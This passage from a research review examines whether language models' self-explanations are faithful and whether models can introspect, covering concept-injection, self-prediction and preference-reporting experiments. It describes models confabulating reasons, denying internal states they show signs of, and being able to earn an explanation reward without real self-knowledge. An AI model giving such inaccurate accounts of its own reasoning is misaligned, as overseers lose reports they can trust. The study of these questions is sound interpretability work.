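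Another assumption is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs if and only if it gives similar answers. But a sentence that looks irrelevant to a person can change a model's answer, so a test based on this assumption may label an explanation unfaithful when the model is only sensitive to wording.

Tests that delete words also assume that each part of the input contributes separately. But a model may still label a review as positive after researchers remove every opinion word, because it relies on general knowledge instead. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can be evidence against an explanation that attributed the label to those words. Their criticism applies more to how researchers interpret the result than to the test itself. Deleting words can also produce unnatural text that the model refuses to process, and a refusal provides little evidence about its original answer.

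They suggest treating self-explanations partly as arguments for people to evaluate. For example, a model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. The doctor can check whether a symptom supports a diagnosis without knowing whether it influenced the model. But she can't tell from this whether the model would have answered differently for a woman with the same symptoms. To learn that, she needs a faithful explanation or a direct test.

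### Training models to mention what mattered

Researchers could also train models to give better explanations, but the training could reward explanations that only sound right. Cheah and colleagues criticize an earlier method, MARIO, for this. In MARIO, a second model judges how well an explanation supports the correct answer. An explanation can support that answer very well while omitting the bias that led to it.

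Cheah and colleagues based their reward on the model's own behaviour instead. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and checked whether the answer changed. In one example, a person stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose a motive. Adding that he did so "secretly" might change the answer from wanting to help to wanting to take credit. The reward is

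r = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion exactly when it changed the answer, and 0 otherwise

To measure success, they calculated the correlation between influence and mention over many questions. Suppose an insertion changes the answer in 50 of 100 cases, and the explanation mentions it in 40 of those and in 10 of the others. The correlation is

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6

A model that always or never mentioned the insertion would score zero.

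Researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. With random words, the correlation between these replies and the real effects rose from 0.110 or less to 0.537 for Llama 3.1 and 0.552 for Qwen3. But when asked to explain their answers, the trained models often still wrote that the word had made no difference when it had.

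Training with the reward improved the explanations. The correlation rose to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen with random words, and to 0.664 and 0.607 with users' opinions. The paper also reports 0.664 and 0.607 for the yes-or-no training with opinions, so one pair may be a mistake. Performance held up on datasets that the models hadn't trained on, but mostly didn't transfer between random words and opinions. The exception was Llama, which scored 0.178 on opinions after training on random words.

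Scores may have improved partly for reasons other than better explanations. Before training, the researchers recorded which insertions mattered to the models' answers. They didn't update these records as the models changed, so a model's score could rise because its answers had shifted to match them. Explanations also became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion, which reduces the risk of a false mention but gives the reader less information. The researchers found no increase in copying text from the prompt, which might also have earned the reward.

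The reward depends on whether a word appears in the explanation, not on whether the explanation describes the word's role correctly. A model could do fairly well by learning which kinds of insertion usually change answers and mentioning those, without detecting anything about its own decision. Comparing its explanations with guesses by another model, as Mayne and colleagues did, would help show whether it had learned more than this.

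## Whether models can report their own internal states

Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations are slightly more useful for predicting its answers than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. This may be because a model has some access to its own internal states. If that access were reliable, people could learn how a network reached an answer by asking it, which would be much easier than tracing a circuit.

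### What a report has to satisfy

A report counts as introspection only if it is accurate and depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. It also has to be better than what an observer could work out from the same outside evidence.

An accurate self-report isn't enough to show that a model has examined its internal states. A model may correctly write that it is a transformer because it learned to write this in training, without having examined its own architecture. A report can also depend on an internal state without giving an observer any new information. If a researcher steers a model towards the subject of bread, the model may write a few sentences about bread and then remark that something seems to be influencing it, which anyone could infer from those sentences.

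In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counts a report as introspective only if the state affects the report internally, not through text the model has already written. The model must also register the state before reporting it. Suppose a researcher strengthens a model's internal representation of the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because that has become the most likely next word. The answer is accurate and depends on the state, but the model needn't have recognised the state. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence of such recognition.

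Comsa and Shanahan proposed a looser definition of introspection in 2025, which accepts any accurate report with a causal link to the state. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that this is too loose, using as a test case temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A model that has just written a strange sentence can infer that its temperature is high, but any other model that reads the sentence can infer the same thing. On the stricter definition, a report is introspective only if the process behind it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

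*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection as a model's access to facts about itself that can't be derived from its training data alone. One such fact might be how the model would answer a question it has never seen. Lindsey calls this ability self-modelling and would keep the word "introspection" for access to internal states. A person can know that she would choose tea over coffee without observing anything in her mind at the time, so one ability could easily exist without the other.

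### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. For example, they asked what the second letter of the model's response would be if it had to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The models had to answer without first writing any reasoning.

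The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on kinds of prompt that neither had trained on.

| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
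| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the difference can't be due to one of them being better at the task. More examples didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new training in predicting its own behaviour. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it hadn't just memorised facts about how it used to behave.

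Binder and colleagues suggest that the model partly simulates itself, using its usual parameters to compute the answer it would give and then working out the second letter of that answer. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a model can't compute a whole story before writing its first word.

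The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change the model's answer. These are the cases where a user would most want a model to predict its own behavior accurately. Llama predicted its own responses with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o, given examples of Llama's behavior, predicted them with 76.5% accuracy.

Similarity between models could also explain the successes. Song and colleagues reported in 2025 that models are better at predicting other models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. They found that a model had no advantage in predicting itself beyond that similarity. They also asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical and compared the judgements with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements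 tracked its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

More recent results also disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect answers, each on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. Both models improved a great deal, and they did as well when trained on the other's behaviour as on their own. The training was useful even though it gave no sign of privileged access, so a self-report can help people without being introspective.

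### Planting a concept and asking about it

Self-prediction experiments compare a model's reports with its behaviour, whereas Lindsey compared Claude's reports with an internal state he had created. He recorded Claude's activations on requests such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words, which gave him a vector for each of 50 concepts. He then told the model he might inject thoughts into it, added one of the vectors to its residual stream, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

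A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, wrote coherently, and claimed to detect the thought before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could have succeeded by noticing the injection from its own reply. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released models claimed to detect one. A model with a 3% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 100 trials.

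The 20% applies to the layer and injection strength that worked best, so it's closer to a maximum than to an average. When the injection was too weak, the model usually failed to detect it. When it was too strong, the concept dominated the output, and one model injected with "dust" described a faint speck of dust as if seeing it.

Lindsey checked several simpler explanations. The injections might have made the model more likely to say yes to anything, but they didn't increase yes answers to unrelated questions. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because that let it talk about the concept, so Lindsey told it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

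But the ability depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 replies suggested the model had noticed the concept. The model often added details, for example that the thought felt intense or out of place. The experiment didn't test these details, and Lindsey thinks the model may have made them up.

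Another of his experiments resembles the choice blindness studies, in which people defended a choice they hadn't made. He put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally said it was an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector earlier in the conversation, Claude more often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for having thought of it. Injecting a random concept didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the word had appeared. So Claude's answer seems to have depended partly on an earlier internal state, as introspection requires, even though its explanation of why it had thought of bread was false.

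### Noticing without knowing what

When a model detects an injected vector and names its concept, the correct name is less convincing than the detection. A vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it recognises anything, as with the word "love" in Lindsey's example. The vector has no such direct connection to the idea of an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports an argument that detection is therefore the strongest evidence available that a model isn't just blurting out the concept.

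Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, separated detecting an injection from identifying the injected concept. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, counting only coherent replies. Neither model had false alarms, but the researchers ran only 30 trials without an injection for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The rate of correct identification was at most 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama at any layer.

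Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses weren't related in meaning to the concepts the researchers had injected, whereas someone who dimly perceived "ocean" might say "river" or "water". Even excluding "apple", the guesses tended to be common, pleasant, concrete things.

Three further experiments also suggest that detection and identification are separate:

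- The researchers made the model's previous reply consist of the injected word. At one layer, this raised Qwen's correct identifications from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection never rose by more than 11.4 percentage points at any layer.
- They stopped the injection just before the model began its answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but at the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less.
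- They counted the words before each guess. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while correct ones took up to about 43 words, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then arrive at the concept by other means, partly because the continuing injection makes the right word more likely. Lindsey had suggested a similar mechanism, which detects when activations differ from what the context would normally produce.

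Even detection needs careful controls. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say yes when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At a setting where it said yes more often about itself, it still claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the question about its own injection more often than this, so it probably does detect some injections, but a single yes is weak evidence that it has detected one.

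A model's denial that it has an internal state is also weak evidence. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied any injection, even though its middle layers contained clear signs of one, which faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6%. Training may teach models to deny having internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* observes that introspection and refusal are in tension in many current models, and Lindsey found that some older Claude models were better at introspection in versions trained to avoid refusals.

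Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also argue that the model has some information about which concept they injected. With nine equally likely concepts, a perfect report would carry log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. They recovered 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept raises its probability anyway, so the information may be present without the model having recognised the concept.

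### Training models to describe their own workings

Models may report their internal states poorly because they have not been trained to do it well. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the results of existing interpretability methods as training targets. They inserted the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature into a model in place of a word, and trained the model to write the feature's existing description. All the features came from Llama 3.1 8B, but the team trained several models to describe them.

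The first score in the table measures how closely the descriptions of new features matched the existing descriptions. The second measures how well a description of an entire activation vector predicted which words would produce similar activations. Both scores are out of 100.

| Model trained to describe Llama 3.1 8B | Features | Entire activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
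| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| No trained model: copy the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B described its own internal states better than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did, and far better than Qwen did when the input was an entire activation. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, and found similar patterns when they trained models to predict the results of activation patching or of deleting part of a prompt. But Llama 3 8B, a separate model from the same family, described Llama 3.1 8B just as well as Llama 3.1 8B described itself. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar internal representations, which is close to what Song and colleagues had argued about self-prediction. Llama 3.1 70B's feature score also rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when the researchers improved the conversion of the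 smaller model's activations into the larger one's format.

The researchers trained one copy of Llama to describe another, fixed copy and gave it that copy's activations as input, much as they would with an activation verbaliser. So this is also not quite a model reporting on itself. Similarly, a person who reads her own brain scan may report her state correctly, but she isn't introspecting in the usual sense.

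Learning to explain itself can also change a model's behaviour, which can leave a fixed answer key describing an earlier version of the model. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) investigated which version a trained model describes. They asked Qwen3-8B how its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed, and trained it on the replies that were correct for the original model. They also penalised it for departing from its original behaviour, although this didn't prevent every change.

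Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. According to the answer key, removing the hint changes the answer, but this is no longer true of the trained model. The trained model had never received a correct explanation of its new behaviour. Even so, in cases where the two versions differed like this, its explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints on exam questions, 82% for judgements of people's behaviour in personal disputes, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request.

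The effect disappeared without the penalty. Models trained only on explanations drifted further from their original behaviour, and their explanations fitted that original behaviour better than their new behaviour. When Guo and colleagues patched activations into the models, changes that affected the answer usually affected the explanation in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.527 without it. So the model seems to have learned to use some of the same internal states for answering and explaining. The patching results are better evidence that the explanations depend on those states than accuracy alone. The researchers do not claim that the model is aware of them.

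### Accurate reports that nobody trained

The reports in those experiments came from training on explanations. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found that accurate reports can also appear without such training. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with random preferences. Gregor Samsa, for example, might choose between washing machines by their noise, price and three other attributes. The training data included only the characters' choices, not statements of how much each attribute mattered to them.

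This experiment resembles the one in which people chose between homes and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers used the model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. In a separate conversation that didn't include those choices, they asked it to rate each attribute's importance from −100 to 100. The table shows the correlations between the estimated weights and the model's ratings at two points in training.

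| Training steps | Choices and the intended preferences | Self-reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it was choosing. The preferences were random, so it couldn't have used common sense to guess them. Of the five sizes of Qwen3 tested, only the largest learned to describe how it was choosing, and two of the smaller models ended up giving reports that tended to be the opposite of their choices.

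To look for a reason inside the network, the researchers removed what training had added to some of the layers. They found that the later version of the model relied on preference information five or six layers earlier than the first version did. They suspect that a model can describe its preferences only if it stores them early enough for the later layers that produce descriptions to use. A further experiment supports this: a smaller model of 40 layers reported its preferences poorly after ordinary training, but did much better when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

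Atkinson and colleagues call a report grounded if it arises from the process it describes. To test for grounding, they calculated how much each component of what the model had learned mattered when it made a choice, and how much it mattered when it reported its preferences. If d and r are the two lists of importance scores, their similarity is

d · r / (|d| |r|)

With three components, importance scores of (3, 4, 0) for choices and (4, 3, 0) for reports have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. If the reports depended entirely on the third component, with scores of (0, 0, 5), the similarity would be zero. A high value means that the model uses mostly the same components to make its choices and to report on them.

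The study compared 32 models that reported their preferences accurately with 32 that chose equally well but reported inaccurately. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The study also kept only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other task. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many components to recover the same share of the effect.

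The similarity can be calculated without reading the reports, so the test could in principle be useful where people can't check a report directly. But the two groups' scores overlap, and a low score is only weak evidence against a report. Some accurate models had low scores, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these might be "correct confabulators", which give the right answer through a process unrelated to their choices. Also, every accurate model was built on the later version of the network and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, so other differences between the versions could have contributed to the result.

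### Whether a self-explanation could ever be complete

Even a well-trained model might be limited in how much it could report. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so a report of 100 tokens carries at most about 1,700 bits. A model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, like Llama 3.1 8B, computes 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 state values for every token it processes. At 16 bits each, these values take up about 2.1 million bits, more than 1,200 times what the report can hold.

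A short report therefore can't reproduce an arbitrary internal state, but a complete record of the state wouldn't be an explanation anyway. A doctor wants to know whether the patient's sex affected the diagnosis, and a yes-or-no answer takes one bit. Current models also report much less than a short report could hold. The best result Pearson-Vogel and colleagues obtained was about one bit of information about the injected concept, although a single token could have carried all 3.2 bits.

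A full report of the state for one token would take about 126,000 tokens, and writing each of those would involve another 131,072 values. If the model also had to explain how it wrote the report, it would never finish, because each addition would need explaining too. A system can contain a complete description of its fixed parts, as programs that print their own source code show, but it can't keep a complete record of everything it is doing, including keeping the record.

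This regress matters only if the report must also describe how it was produced. A witness can describe a car accident without describing how her memory works, and we can check whether her memory is reliable by comparing her statements with a recording. Similarly, Guo and colleagues patched activations to investigate what an explanation depended on, so they didn't need the model to explain its explanation.

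A more serious argument is that training adjusts a model according to the words it writes, so two mechanisms that write the same words get the same reward. That may be why Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 didn't match the method it used. A stricter answer key doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that has learned how models like it usually behave can match the key without drawing on its own state. The results of *Would this change your answer?* are what we would expect if models did this.

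The argument shows that training doesn't guarantee grounded reports, but training could still produce them. Using the same internal states to act and to report may be the easiest way for a network to get its reports right. Something like this seems to have happened in the experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Atkinson and colleagues, although in both cases it depended on details of the training, such as the penalty for changed behaviour or the layer where the model stored its preferences.

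None of these arguments rules out a true and useful summary. A report such as "I chose mainly by price" can be accurate, depend on the weights the model used, and correctly predict its next choice, even though it leaves out nearly everything that happened in the network. But it would be an output explanation, like the weights that people reported for homes.

### How far the comparison with people goes

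Some of the models' mistakes look much like human confabulation. The shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings and the model that reported carrying the one both gave the explanation an outsider would have expected. Lederman and Mahowald make the same comparison, because their models detect that something has happened and then produce a conventional account of it, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do.

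A person who confabulates normally believes what she says, but it's unclear what believing would mean for a language model. The model might have an internal state that plays the role of such a belief, or it might only be producing a likely continuation of the text, and its words would be the same in both cases.

Models also learn to talk about themselves from a huge number of human self-descriptions. Children learn words for feelings from other people too, but they learn to apply them to states they already have. A model can learn that people describe an unexpected thought as an intrusion, and repeat that description when asked about injected thoughts, whether or not it has a state that fits it. Fluent, detailed reports are therefore weaker evidence of an inner state in a model than in a person.

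In other respects, self-reports are easier to improve and test in models than in people. People rarely find out whether the reasons they gave for a choice were the real ones, so they have little chance to get better at giving them. Binder and colleagues gave a model 30,000 verified facts about its own behaviour. Researchers can also ask a model about each choice in a fresh conversation, so that it can't read its earlier answers and make its report consistent with them, whereas a person would remember their earlier answers.

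The largest difference is that researchers can check a model's report against its internal states by changing an activation and seeing whether the answer and the explanation change together. So far they have done this mostly where they already knew the correct report, because they had planted the concept or chosen the preferences that the model was reporting. When a model in ordinary use explains a medical diagnosis, nobody knows the correct report in advance. Atkinson and colleagues' test for grounding can distinguish groups of models, but it can't yet establish that a single report is grounded.
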